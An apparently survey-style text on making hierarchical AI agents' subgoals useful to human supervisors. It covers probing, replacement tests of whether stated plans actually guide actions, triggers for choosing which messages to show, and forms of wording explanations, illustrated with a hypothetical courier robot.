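A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no upper level and no explicit model of the game.

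The researchers trained the probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. For training data, they let the agent play 3,000 episodes and labelled each moment with what happened afterwards. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the information came from the agent's own processing. Together, the predictions look like arrows running from a box to a target, and a display could name that target as a subgoal.

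Bush and colleagues then added the probes' vectors to the agent's internal activations to make it choose a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts when the route was for the agent itself, depending on the layer of the network, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it was for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in 4 to 34 per cent. These results are much stronger evidence than prediction alone that the probed information guides behaviour, because a probe can pick up information that the agent carries but doesn't use.

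Probing requires access to the network, many labelled episodes and a good guess about what the agent might represent. The decoded plans sometimes lacked an arrow. They also changed as the agent computed, so a display that reads a plan too early shows one the agent may still revise. In one example, the agent changed which target it planned to use for a box. Predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

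### Subgoals in words

Since 2025, several vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, have produced their subgoals as ordinary sentences. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the upper level reads an open-ended request and writes short commands for the lower level. *Actions as Language* (2025) adds a written description of the movement between the subtask and the actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists drawn paths, pictures of the desired scene and motion commands as alternatives to sentences. The lower level in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) accepts several kinds of command.

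Users can read a subgoal written as a sentence without decoding it, but the model has to learn to write it, often from examples that people have labelled. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) used recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks, with captions such as "move the green circle near to the green star". They note that developers usually evaluate such models by whether the whole task succeeds and don't check whether the intermediate sentences are correct.

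The survey writes the two levels as a product:

π(actions | observations) = π_low(actions | images, robot state, z) × π_high(z | images, instruction),

where z is the subgoal and the instruction is the overall task. The lower level receives the images as well as z. If the images make it obvious what to do next, the lower level can do that and ignore the sentence.

*Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". (A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer.) *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) looks for a related problem in driving models. An annotator compared 200 pairs of responses from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The training often improved the planned path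 even where the written reasoning was unchanged or worse.

### Replacing the subgoal

The most direct way to check faithfulness is to replace the subgoal, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. For a driving model, Foutter and colleagues require that the planned path turn right if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", and that the model be unable to recover the old manoeuvre from the camera image.

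Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, ran such a test on a hierarchical robot model that they had adapted for the purpose. Its upper level outputs a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. Its lower level turns these into movements and also sees the camera images and the instruction. The researchers erased the target by setting it to the arm's current position. Because the lower level uses random noise to generate its movements, they compared the effect with that of fresh noise:

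S = (median change in the actions after replacing the target) ÷ (median change after redrawing the noise).

S was 0.6 per cent. Swapping the main camera image gave 281 per cent and swapping the instruction 158 per cent, so the lower level was responsive in general but practically ignored the target. Next, they erased the targets throughout 500 simulated episodes and measured

U = success rate with the original plan − success rate with the targets erased.

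U was zero, and the model succeeded 91.0 per cent of the time either way. A display of its target positions would have looked convincing but had almost nothing to do with how the arm moved.

Giving the lower level a subgoal as input doesn't guarantee that the subgoal will guide its behaviour. How the lower level learns also matters. In Xie and colleagues' model, the lower level received a target as input, but the model learned by imitating demonstrations in which the images often made the next movement clear without the target. Subgoals seem more likely to guide behaviour in the cooking agent HA², because its rewards encouraged the lower level to use the assigned subtask, but only a replacement test would settle whether they do.

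A large S isn't enough either. When the researchers fed the target into every layer of the lower level, S rose to 348 per cent, but success fell to 15 per cent because the arm followed the target and hardly used its camera. They then blurred the targets during training, sometimes hid them altogether, and let them influence only the early, rough stage of generating a movement. With these changes, S fell to 42.6 per cent, success rose to 96.2 per cent, and erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 points. They trained each version only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

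In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated robot's written reasoning influences its actions. They gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, which normally led it to write reasoning about the wrong object too. In one condition, they replaced that reasoning with what the model writes when the instruction is correct. This raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the text did influence the actions. Success was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction, whereas the researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction evidently still affected the actions directly.

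A designer can run a replacement test without moving the robot. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this by returning to recorded states, changing a noun in the instruction, and generating new actions. The same approach works for a subgoal, but the replacement should call for different actions. If we replace the courier's "west door" with "charging dock", even a robot that follows its subgoals perfectly will drive the same way for the first two minutes. Replacing it with "east door" should make the robot turn round at once.

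The test needs adapting for Das and colleagues' planner, which adds meal labels to a finished plan, so overwriting a label would change nothing. The equivalent test is to remove the meal from the orders and plan again. If "chop the tomato" was there for the salad, it should disappear from the new plan.

### Counting how often the agent gets there

The reach rate is the share of stated subgoals that the agent reaches. It is easy to compute from recordings, but it depends on how close the agent must get for a subgoal to count as reached. It also has to be compared with how often the agent reaches the same place without stating it as a subgoal. Suppose the courier states "west door" on 50 trips and reaches the door on 40 of them, or 80 per cent. If it also passes the west door on 78 per cent of its other trips, the user learns very little from the message.

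A low rate of reaching subgoals may only mean that the lower level hasn't learned to reach them yet or that they are impossible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) names both causes. The explanation can still be faithful in either case. A high rate doesn't prove faithfulness, because an agent can reach a subgoal for unrelated reasons.

### Counting changes before completion

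A designer should also count how many stated subgoals the agent replaces before reaching them. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the upper level writes a subtask at every inference step, and the lower level switches whenever the subtask changes. As with HA², the upper level can choose the same subtask again, so the subtask need not change at every step.

If the courier states 12 subgoals on a trip and replaces 9 before reaching them, it abandons 75 per cent. The program has to count "go to the west door" and "head for the western exit" as the same subgoal, or changes of wording will inflate the figure. The stated subgoals can still be faithful when the rate is high, because each may have governed the agent for the second or two that it lasted. But the user can't then rely on the current message to predict where the agent will end up.

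### Comparing the stated subgoal with the movement

The last check compares the stated subgoal with one inferred from the agent's movement. A simple way to infer it is to calculate how much time the agent would have wasted if it were heading for a given place. This is the time it has already spent plus the time it still needs to get there, minus the time of the fastest trip from the start. The table shows the wasted time for the courier as it drives west.

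| Possible subgoal | Minutes wasted after 1 minute | Minutes wasted after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| West door | 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 | 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 |
| Charging dock | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 |
| East door | 1 + 7 − 6 = 2 | 3 + 9 − 6 = 6 |

After one minute, the robot's movement fits a trip to either the west door or the charging dock. After three minutes, it fits only the west door. If the display still shows "charging dock" at that point, the displayed subgoal doesn't match the robot's movement. The method assumes that the robot drives efficiently, so a detour through the canteen could make an accurate display look wrong.

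For robots that handle objects, Wulff and colleagues train a separate model to score how well a sentence fits the images and the movement. They also use the score for training. The robot model produces several pairs of sentence and movement, and the upper level learns to prefer the highest-scoring pair over the lowest-scoring one. Once a designer has trained on the score, it is no longer an independent check. The training changes only the upper level, so that level might raise the score by describing what the lower level was going to do anyway.

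Foutter and colleagues state a further limit of agreement as a formal result. A model's actions will be consistent with its reasoning if the reasoning determines them, but they can also be consistent if the model computes them in some other way and produces text that happens to match. Checking for agreement can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation but can't prove that an explanation is faithful.

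### What a failed check means for the user

If replacing the subgoal doesn't change what the agent does, the user should not rely on it when deciding whether to interrupt. The agent may act badly when the subgoal looks sensible, or be doing fine when it looks strange. Editing the subgoal won't correct the agent either, so if it does something wrong, she has to stop it or take over the controls. The designer would do better to remove the subgoal from the screen than to leave it there with a warning.

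If replacing the subgoal changes the agent's behaviour but the agent rarely reaches its subgoals, the displayed subgoal still shows what the agent is attempting, and is worth reading alongside its record of failures. When the agent's movement doesn't match its stated subgoal, replacing the subgoal helps to find the cause. If the agent responds to the new subgoal, it is probably executing the old one badly; otherwise, it is probably following something other than its stated subgoal.

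All these results depend on which situations the designer tested. Trinh and colleagues chose their tasks from the only one of four benchmark sets in which language alone determines the goal, so the written reasoning was unusually likely to affect what the robot did. A robot might follow its stated subgoal in those tasks but rely on its camera in others. If a designer wants users to rely on the message when the west gate is locked, the designer has to run the replacement test with the gate locked.

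## Choosing which subgoals to show, and when

Even a faithful subgoal is of little use if it appears too late or among too many others. Fernandes and Sardinha had the second problem with their cooking agent. Its upper level chooses a subtask at every step, and the game runs at ten steps a second, so an 80-second round contains 800 choices. In a pilot, they showed these choices continuously to eight graduate students, who couldn't follow or react to the messages and concentrated on the game instead. The agent often switched subtasks even when the work was going steadily. This didn't harm the cooking, but it confused people who read each message as an intention.

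Das and colleagues' kitchen planner largely avoids this problem because it makes one proposal at a time and each subgoal covers a whole meal. When a trained agent makes many choices a second, the designer has to decide which ones to tell the user about.

### The Overcooked agent's four triggers

The agent's twelve subtasks come from the game's "interact" action, which a cook uses to pick up, put down or serve things. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues listed every result this action can have and added "unknown" for everything else. In their original design, the upper level first rules out currently impossible subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot when the agent isn't holding one. It then gives each of the others a probability.

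Fernandes and Sardinha kept the twelve subtasks but added a filter between the upper level and the user. Four events can trigger a message:

- **Blocking:** the user's cook is on the agent's target tile or one tile from its intended path.
- **Critical path:** the agent selects a subtask that the soup needs next, such as adding the last onion.
- **Distance:** the agent has travelled a set number of tiles since the last message.
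- **Subtask change:** the upper level switches to a new subtask, not counting brief switches to "unknown".

After each message, the filter sends nothing for six seconds, so a round of 800 choices produces at most about 14 messages. A text message stays on the screen for four seconds, during which the upper level makes 40 more choices. One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another, and began to pay more attention to its movements than to its messages.

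These triggers suit a teammate who has to avoid collisions and share the work, but none of them checks whether the agent has chosen well. Suppose the agent goes to fetch a second dish when only one soup is cooking. The subtask-change trigger would normally send a message about this, but not if the filter had sent a routine message two seconds earlier. In the full trial, the messages made no significant difference to the scores.

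### What a message is worth

Someone who supervises an agent needs messages that help her catch bad choices. The expected benefit of a message is roughly

benefit = p × c × g − (1 − p) × f × l − m.

Here p is the probability that the agent's choice is bad, c is how much the message raises the user's chance of catching a bad choice, and g is the number of points she can still recover. The message may also raise her chance of overruling a good choice; f is the size of that increase, and l is the number of points she loses by making that mistake. The last term, m, is the number of points she loses by reading the message.

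Suppose that for the courier robot p is 0.2, c is 0.5, f is 0.05, l is 2 and m is 0.1. When the robot sets off for the west door, the user can recover 3 points, so the message is worth 0.30 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.12 points. A minute later she can recover only 1 point, so the same message is worth 0.10 − 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.08 points, and it would be better not to show it.

A designer will rarely know all these numbers, but they help in judging four criteria for choosing messages: how much the options differ in value, whether the agent's action could serve several subgoals, whether the user can recognise and rank the subgoal, and whether she can still reverse the choice. These criteria rest mostly on reasoning, because neither Das and colleagues nor Fernandes and Sardinha compared them in their user studies.

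### Large differences between the options

The user gains little by correcting a choice between two options worth nearly the same. A program could therefore announce high-stakes choices, where the agent's highest and lowest option values are far apart. It could also announce close calls, where the two highest values are nearly equal and the agent may have ranked them wrongly. The value gap between the best option and the chosen one doesn't help here, because the agent normally chooses the option it rates highest, so the gap is zero by its own estimates.

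In the table, the courier goes west for three different reasons. The true values are still 8 for the east door, 6 for the dock and 5 for the west door, so each mistake loses the courier 3 points. A choice counts as a close call if the best two estimates are within 2 points, and as high-stakes if the spread is at least 3.

| Error in the robot's estimates | East | Dock | West | Close call? | High stakes? |
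|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the west gate as open | 8 | 6 | 9 | Yes, lead of 1 | Yes, spread of 3 |
| Also expects a very fast route beyond the gate | 8 | 6 | 12 | No, lead of 4 | Yes, spread of 6 |
| Treats the gate as open and overrates the dock | 8 | 8 | 9 | Yes, lead of 1 | No, spread of 1 |

The second row shows the main weakness of selecting by the agent's own values. The more the robot overrates the west door, the larger that option's lead, and the less the decision looks like a close call. A confidently wrong robot would therefore go west without sending a message. The high-stakes rule catches this error but misses the one in the third row. Using both rules would catch all three errors, but the user would again have to read about almost every choice. With these thresholds, the program would skip a choice only if the best option led by more than 2 points and the whole spread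 was under 3.

The Overcooked agent doesn't supply these numbers, because its upper level outputs probabilities instead of option values. Probabilities of 48 and 47 per cent for two subtasks show that the agent barely favours one over the other, but not how many points depend on the choice. The agent can also give 99 per cent to the wrong subtask.

The designer therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on the agent's estimates. A sensor on the west gate could trigger a message whenever the gate's state differs from what it was during training. The program could also announce a random tenth of the choices it would otherwise skip. If the courier makes the same mistake on every trip, the user has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one message about it within ten trips. Random messages are much less useful against a mistake that happens only once.

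### Actions that fit several subgoals

If the courier spends its first minute driving west, it could be heading for the dock or the west door, whereas driving east fits only the east door. A program can count how many named subgoals fit the movement so far and give priority to showing the name when several fit, since that is when it tells the user most.

This criterion has to account for timing. Before the robot moves, when a warning is most useful, all three destinations are still possible. An action's ambiguity also doesn't matter if all the subgoals it fits are equally good.

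A subgoal's name must let the user tell which strategy the agent is following. In the cooking game Overcooked, a cook who picks up an onion may carry it round the kitchen to a pot or leave it on the middle counter for the other cook. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the second strategy as more efficient but riskier, because it fails if the other cook doesn't cooperate. The agent's subtask is "pick up onion from dispenser" in both cases, so showing that name doesn't tell the user which strategy to expect.

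### Subgoals that the user recognises and can rank

A user who doesn't know about the west door can't object when the agent chooses it as a subgoal. Research on how people plan gives some idea of which subgoals they are likely to have in mind.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. Their example is a walk from work to the post office. Someone who passes a café every morning may plan the walk in two parts, first to the café and then to the post office. The theory scores each part as

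score = −(number of steps) − (time spent planning).

In a made-up example, a direct route takes 10 steps and 30 units of planning, for a score of −40. A route past the café takes 11 steps and 17 units of planning, for a score of −28. Thinking about the café is therefore worthwhile, even though the walk is one step longer.

To test the theory, the researchers had 806 participants learn their way around networks of eight places. They used 30 different networks, scrambled the layouts and hid most of the connections during each trip, so that participants couldn't follow a map. Afterwards they asked which place participants would visit along the way or set as a subgoal. The answers best matched betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places.

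The stated subgoals were only weakly related to the routes participants had taken. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. Participants were also planning their own trips rather than judging an agent's choice.

People may use other cues when they can see the layout. *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023) added spatial distance to Correa and colleagues' theory and predicted which of two paths through a maze most participants would choose.

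More recent work suggests that such preferences can come from experience. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to predict shortest routes. Where several routes were equally short, the networks learned to favour those through central places, although the training data gave each route equal weight. Networks trained on random routes, or on routes that visit every place once, did not develop this preference. If people learn in a similar way, a newcomer may not yet have the subgoals that an experienced user has, so designers should test recognition on newcomers as well as experts.

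The most recognisable subgoals may also be the least useful for catching mistakes. In the two-room grid, every trip between the rooms passes through the doorway D. Users would easily understand "go to the doorway", but they would see the same message whether the agent's destination in the next room was good or bad. The display should also show the destination if the agent may have chosen it badly.

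Users can recognise a subgoal without being able to judge whether it is better than another. The designer can test this by showing users a situation and two subgoals, one known to be better, and asking them to choose. If they do no better than chance, telling them which of those subgoals the agent has chosen will lead them to overrule its good choices about as often as its bad ones.

### Subgoals that the user expects and the agent leaves out

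Users also leave some subgoals unstated because they assume any plan the agent chooses will achieve them. In an example from *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she expects to walk through the city centre, which she wants to see. The agent sends her by metro, and she misses the city centre.

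The agent's option values can't reveal this mistake if its reward counts only reaching the museum. Tulli and colleagues' method looks for such unstated subgoals before the agent acts:

1. The agent starts with a set of models of how the user may think the world works.
2. In each model, it looks for bottlenecks, here meaning states that lie on every route to the goal. To test a state, it sets the penalty for passing through it higher than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way round, so the state is not a bottleneck.
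3. It treats all the bottlenecks as possible subgoals of the user and works out which of them it can achieve together.
4. If it can't reach one of them, it asks the user whether that one is necessary.
5. It asks about the reachable ones only if it can't achieve them all together. It stops when it has a plan that covers every subgoal the user may still want, or knows that no such plan exists.

Asking about the unreachable states first provably minimizes the expected number of questions. In simulated mazes of 64 cells, this method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In a four-room grid of the same size, both approaches needed 3.2.

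They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question. The first robot asked 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and 5 in an office scenario. Of the participants, 37 (68.5 per cent) said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question, although the preference was not statistically significant in the office scenario alone. Participants chose which robot they would buy but didn't supervise either one, so this doesn't show that targeted questions help people catch more mistakes. The method also assumes that users know which subgoals they want when asked and answer correctly.

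Suppose the courier robot's user thinks someone stamps every parcel at the reception desk, but the robot can't climb the step in front of the desk. If the message is only "east door", the user has to work out that the parcel will go out unstamped. A question about the desk raises the problem before the robot leaves.

### Choices that the user can still reverse

As the courier's trip west shows, an accurate message can come too late to be of much use. It has to arrive early enough for the user to read it and respond before the choice becomes irreversible. If a system only makes recommendations, the designer can show the subgoal alongside each one, before the user acts.

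This criterion conflicts with measures that limit the number of messages. A fixed six-second pause may block an urgent warning that comes just after a trivial message. The designer could let messages about choices that will soon be irreversible skip the pause, as long as this exception stays rare.

The display can also reduce messages by waiting until a subtask has lasted a short time, such as half a second, before announcing it. In Overcooked this would filter out any subtask that the agent drops within five steps. The delay hardly matters if the agent is starting a long walk, but it could be too long if the next action can't be undone. The display should also remove a message as soon as the agent drops the subtask, instead of leaving it up for the full four seconds.

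### How much detail to show

In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) studied how much detail people need when a robot explains its plan. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, and a robot guided them out. The robot first gave a general fact, such as a power cut, that explained several changes at once, including a locked door and a lift out of service. It gave details only if the person still didn't understand why its plan differed from what they expected.

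This took an average of 4.3 explanations per scenario, compared with 9.3 and 9.0 for two earlier methods that didn't group the facts this way. The researchers also inserted random actions to see whether participants would question them. Three of the 36 actions were questionable. Participants flagged an average of 3.2 actions with the grouped explanations, compared with 4.7 and 7.2 with the other methods.

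That result is encouraging for supervision, because the other groups seem to have raised more false alarms. But the averages don't show whether participants flagged the right actions. Also, the "options" that the study grouped were facts about the building, not the robot's courses of action. The study therefore supports starting with the general point, but doesn't show how finely to divide a hierarchical agent's subgoals.

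A sensible rule is to use the broadest name that still separates the agent's choice from its main alternatives. "Deliver the parcel" is too broad for the courier, because all its options are ways to deliver it. "West door" is specific enough, and "turn left, then drive for four minutes" adds details that most users don't need.

The designer can also combine small subtasks into a larger one, but only if the agent is likely to carry out the whole sequence. "Add an onion to the soup" is easier to follow than separate messages about picking up the onion and putting it in the pot. But the Overcooked agent chooses again at every step, so it may pick up the onion and then leave it on a counter. The combined message would then wrongly suggest that the agent was going to finish the sequence.

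### Summaries before the task

Some information, such as a policy summary describing what agents usually do across many episodes, is better given before the task, when the user has time to study it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarised the order in which teams of agents completed tasks and which agents did each one. Their display showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes and how often each occurred. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each agent.

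Boggess and colleagues also generated answers to questions such as "Why don't the robots do this task?". In a second study, with 21 participants, these answers helped people predict what the agents would do. The results of both studies show better understanding, but neither study used hierarchical agents or asked participants to catch bad choices.

Summaries can easily leave out unusual behaviour. In the study's largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so a summary showing three plans would have covered only 3 per cent of them. A designer who wants users to find mistakes should show some rare or damaging choices alongside the most frequent ones.

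A summary helps users spot habits. If the courier robot has taken the west door on 90 of its last 100 trips, a user who knows about the locked gate can object before the next trip begins. She still needs messages during the task, because the summary can't show which door the robot will choose today. Those messages can focus on departures from the usual pattern, but they must also report familiar choices when conditions have changed. Otherwise, she would get no message when the robot chose the west door after someone locked the gate.

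### A selection procedure

A designer could combine these criteria as follows. The thresholds depend on the task, so the designer should set them by trying the display with users.

1. Remove any subgoal that failed the replacement test, since the agent doesn't follow it.
2. Ask intended users to explain and rank the remaining subgoals in sample situations. Rename or regroup those they don't recognise, and give users the missing facts if they can't rank them.
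3. Before the task, show a summary of the agent's usual choices, including some rare and costly ones. Ask about any stop that the user probably expects but the agent can't make.
4. During the task, skip choices where only one option is possible and subgoals that the agent drops almost at once. Don't apply the waiting time if the next action is irreversible.
5. Give priority to choices that the user can still reverse and where a mistake would be costly. Among these, favour actions that fit several subgoals and choices that depart from the summary.
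6. Add triggers that don't depend on the agent's values, such as a change in the environment, and a small random sample of the choices that the program would otherwise skip.
7. Use the broadest name that separates the choice from its main alternatives, and offer more detail on request.
8. Leave a pause between routine messages, let urgent ones through, and remove each message when the agent changes its subgoal.
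9. Record the choices that produced no message as well as those that did. If a bad choice went unannounced, find out which rule excluded it and adjust that rule.

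## Wording the explanation

Once the designer has chosen a subgoal to show, its wording determines what the user can check. The table gives six wordings of the courier robot's choice of the west door. The robot estimates 4 minutes to the door and 7 from there to delivery, but the locked gate makes the second leg take 11.

| Form | Message | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Drive west for the west door." | Whether the west door is a good place to go |
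| Causal link | "Drive west to reach the charging dock or the west door." | Whether driving west is of any use |
| Success probability | "Drive west for the west door. Past success: 95%." | Whether the robot can get there |
| Reward parts | "West door: +20 for delivery, −11 for time." | Whether 11 minutes is realistic |
| Contrast | "West door instead of east door: 11 minutes to delivery instead of 12." | Whether the west door is really faster |
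| Counterfactual | "East door, if the leg after the west door took over 8 minutes (estimate: 7)." | Whether that leg takes more or less than 8 minutes |

Only the last three contain a number that is wrong because the gate is locked. The counterfactual requires the least knowledge from the user, who needs to know only that the detour makes the second leg longer than 8 minutes.

### Labels and causal links

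Das and colleagues produced their labels with a template that names the action, the ingredient or location, and the meal. The planner outputs each step as a line of code. One such line contains the action "cut", the chef, two kitchen stations and "tomato1". From this line, the program extracts the action and the ingredient, looks up the meal, and prints "Chop the tomato for the salad meal".

The causal-link form sometimes gives a meal as the purpose of an action and sometimes gives only the next small step. For the tomato, it gives three different meals. When the planner recommends moving the salmon to the cooking station, the causal link gives the purpose as cooking the salmon, while the label gives it as preparing the teriyaki salmon meal. When the planner recommends finishing the broth, both forms give the soup as the purpose, because no other action comes in between.

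The game shows users a list of meals with their delivery times, so they can check an explanation against the list if it names the meal. If the salmon is due last and another meal is running late, "for the teriyaki salmon meal" shows the user that the system is working on the wrong order. "To cook the salmon" is also true but gives her nothing to compare with the list. In Das and colleagues' study, users avoided more bad recommendations with labels than with causal links, although the difference was significant in only one of two games.

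Causal links are better at exposing a needless step. If the courier makes a detour to fetch a key card, the label "for the east door" gives the user little reason to object, but if the label is "to unlock the east door", a user who knows the door is already open can cancel the detour.

### Success probabilities from past episodes

Neither form shows how likely the agent is to achieve its subgoal. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, calculated this likelihood from a trained agent's record. The agent steered a spaceship around a grid of 100 squares. It had three subgoals in a fixed order: escape from a corner full of black holes, collect a shield, and enter a wormhole that leads home but destroys any ship without the shield.

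For each move a in each square s, the program counts how often the agent made the move during training and how many of those moves belonged to an episode that reached the subgoal:

P(s, a) = (moves in successful episodes) ÷ (moves in all episodes).

A template turns the results into answers. If a user asks why the ship went down instead of left from a square in the corner, the answer is that going down gives a 60 per cent chance of escape, while going left gives only 25 per cent.

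The 60 per cent looks too low, because going down puts the ship one move from safety. It is low because the count includes episodes in which the agent was exploring. Muñoz and colleagues set the exploration rate to 0.7, which usually means that the agent picks 70 per cent of its moves at random. Even after it has learned the right move from the next square, it makes that move with probability only 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475. It flies into one of the two black holes beside that square with probability 2 × 0.7/4 = 0.35. An agent that had stopped exploring would not run this risk, so its chance of success is higher than the message suggests. A designer can avoid this error by counting only episodes recorded after training. The display should also give the number of attempts, since 60 per cent of 5 is much weaker evidence than 60 per cent of 500.

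The researchers also calculated a figure for the whole mission by averaging the figures for the three subgoals. This is the wrong calculation, because the ship has to get through all three stages. If its chances at each stage were 60, 90 and 80 per cent, the average would be 77 per cent, but its chance of getting through all three would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent. The average also ignores whether the ship has the shield, so it gives entering the wormhole the same figure whether that would save the ship or destroy it.

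The bigger problem for a supervisor is that these figures measure how likely the agent is to reach the subgoal, not whether it is worth reaching. The courier nearly always gets to the west door, so "95%" may make the user more likely to accept a bad choice. This kind of figure would be very useful for the steep ramp, where the robot fails nine times out of ten. In the spaceship game, the order of the subgoals was fixed, so the agent could not pick a wrong one. Muñoz and colleagues did not test the messages on users.

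### Reasons drawn from whole games

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Xing and colleagues, 2022) describes HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. HEX-RL keeps a graph of facts about the game, such as which objects are in the room. The H stands for "hierarchically" and refers to how the network weighs different parts of this graph. The agent has no options and no upper level that selects subgoals.

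The agent's immediate explanations name the facts it gave the most weight when choosing an action. In the game Zork, the immediate explanation for climbing a tree is that the agent is on the forest path and can interact with trees. That doesn't help a user judge whether climbing the tree is a good idea. A second kind, the temporally extended explanation, adds that the agent has to go up in order to take an egg from a nest.

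To find such reasons, the program searches hundreds of recorded games in three stages.

1. It estimates how likely one step is, given that another step occurs in the game. The agent can open the egg only if it has taken it, so the probability of "take egg" given "open egg" is 1.
2. A language model trained on games played by people keeps the connections that a human player would be likely to make.
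3. A final filter keeps steps that share an object or a place, and steps that earned points or that the agent rates as especially good or bad.

The result resembles a causal link, but the method infers it from patterns in how the agent played. A planner, by contrast, has a written list of what each action requires. If the agent always picked up a lamp before opening the egg, the first stage would score picking up the lamp as highly as taking the egg. The later stages can remove some of these coincidences. Peng and colleagues found that the method tended to miss important steps in games where many different paths lead to the same state.

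Forty people compared immediate explanations from HEX-RL with explanations that picked out words from the game's text, and most preferred HEX-RL's. In a separate comparison, the temporally extended explanations were significantly better than the immediate ones at helping people understand the agent's actions in light of its goal. The two scored about the same on the other questions.

One question was whether the explanation made people more confident that the agent had made the right choice. A high score is good only if the agent chose well, because an explanation that raises confidence in every choice makes the bad ones harder to catch. Neither comparison measured whether participants could tell bad actions from good ones.

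### Splitting the value into parts

A message can also show what the agent expects to gain and lose. In reward decomposition, the designer divides the reward into parts, and the agent learns a separate value for each. Muñoz and colleagues mention an agent from 2022 that combines this technique with a hierarchy. Its upper level picks one of 121 points on a map as the subgoal, and its lower level drives there in small steps. The lower level's reward has one part for distance from the subgoal and another that penalises being near an obstacle, so the value of a step is

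Q(s, a, g) = Q_distance(s, a, g) + Q_obstacle(s, a, g),

where s is the state, a the step and g the subgoal. The invented numbers below show why g matters.

| Subgoal | Step | Distance | Obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the obstacle | South | −52 | −4 | −56 |
| Behind the obstacle | East | −48 | −10 | −58 |
| With a clear path | South | −44 | −0.5 | −44.5 |
| With a clear path | East | −40 | −1 | −41 |

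The robot goes south in the first case and east in the second. A step east takes it to the same place under either subgoal, but the obstacle value is −10 under one and −1 under the other. The values differ because each covers everything that happens after the step as well as the step itself, and only one subgoal requires the robot to get round the obstacle. The researchers found the same tenfold difference in their experiment.

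Without the subgoal, the numbers are ambiguous. The researchers also trained a flat agent that had to visit two places, one on its left and one on its right, with an obstacle on the left. From the midpoint it slightly preferred to go right, and the obstacle values were very low. An observer could not tell from this whether it would visit the right-hand place first or take one step right and then turn back towards the obstacle. When the researchers changed the agent's input to indicate that it had already been to the right-hand place, the obstacle values became noticeably larger.

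A user who can see the subgoal knows what obstacle value to expect. A value near zero is normal if the path is clear but suspicious if the obstacle is in the way. Even then, the agent may have learned to steer well clear of the obstacle, or it may not yet have learned that the obstacle is dangerous.

The researchers also found that the lower level's value estimates kept changing drastically long after the agent's success rate had neared 100 per cent. Two copies of the agent, saved at different points in training, could therefore drive equally well but give different explanations. A designer who wants to display values has to check that they have settled, even when the success rate is high. The researchers designed the hierarchy and the division of the reward by hand, judged the explanations themselves and ran no user study.

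### Why this subgoal instead of that one

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reports that several studies have found this for questions about plans. In an example from *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), someone who asks why a vehicle took road A wants to know why it didn't take another road. An answer to that question, such as that the other road would have taken longer, is called a contrastive explanation.

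*BXRL* (2026) points out that the explanation for what happened (the fact) depends on the alternative it is compared with (the foil). If the user asks why the courier robot didn't choose the east door, the answer is that it expects to save one minute, but if she asks about the charging dock, the answer is that it expects to save three. The one-minute difference shows how little it would take to change the robot's choice.

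Contrastive explanations can be short because they leave out whatever the two options have in common. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) applies this to agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent going to get coffee fetches its own card instead of someone else's. The explanation gives only two reasons, that the agent's own card is available and that it prefers to use that one. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the method combines the reasons for all the valid alternatives, which can make the explanation longer. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) also describes only the differences between two plans, to save communication time.

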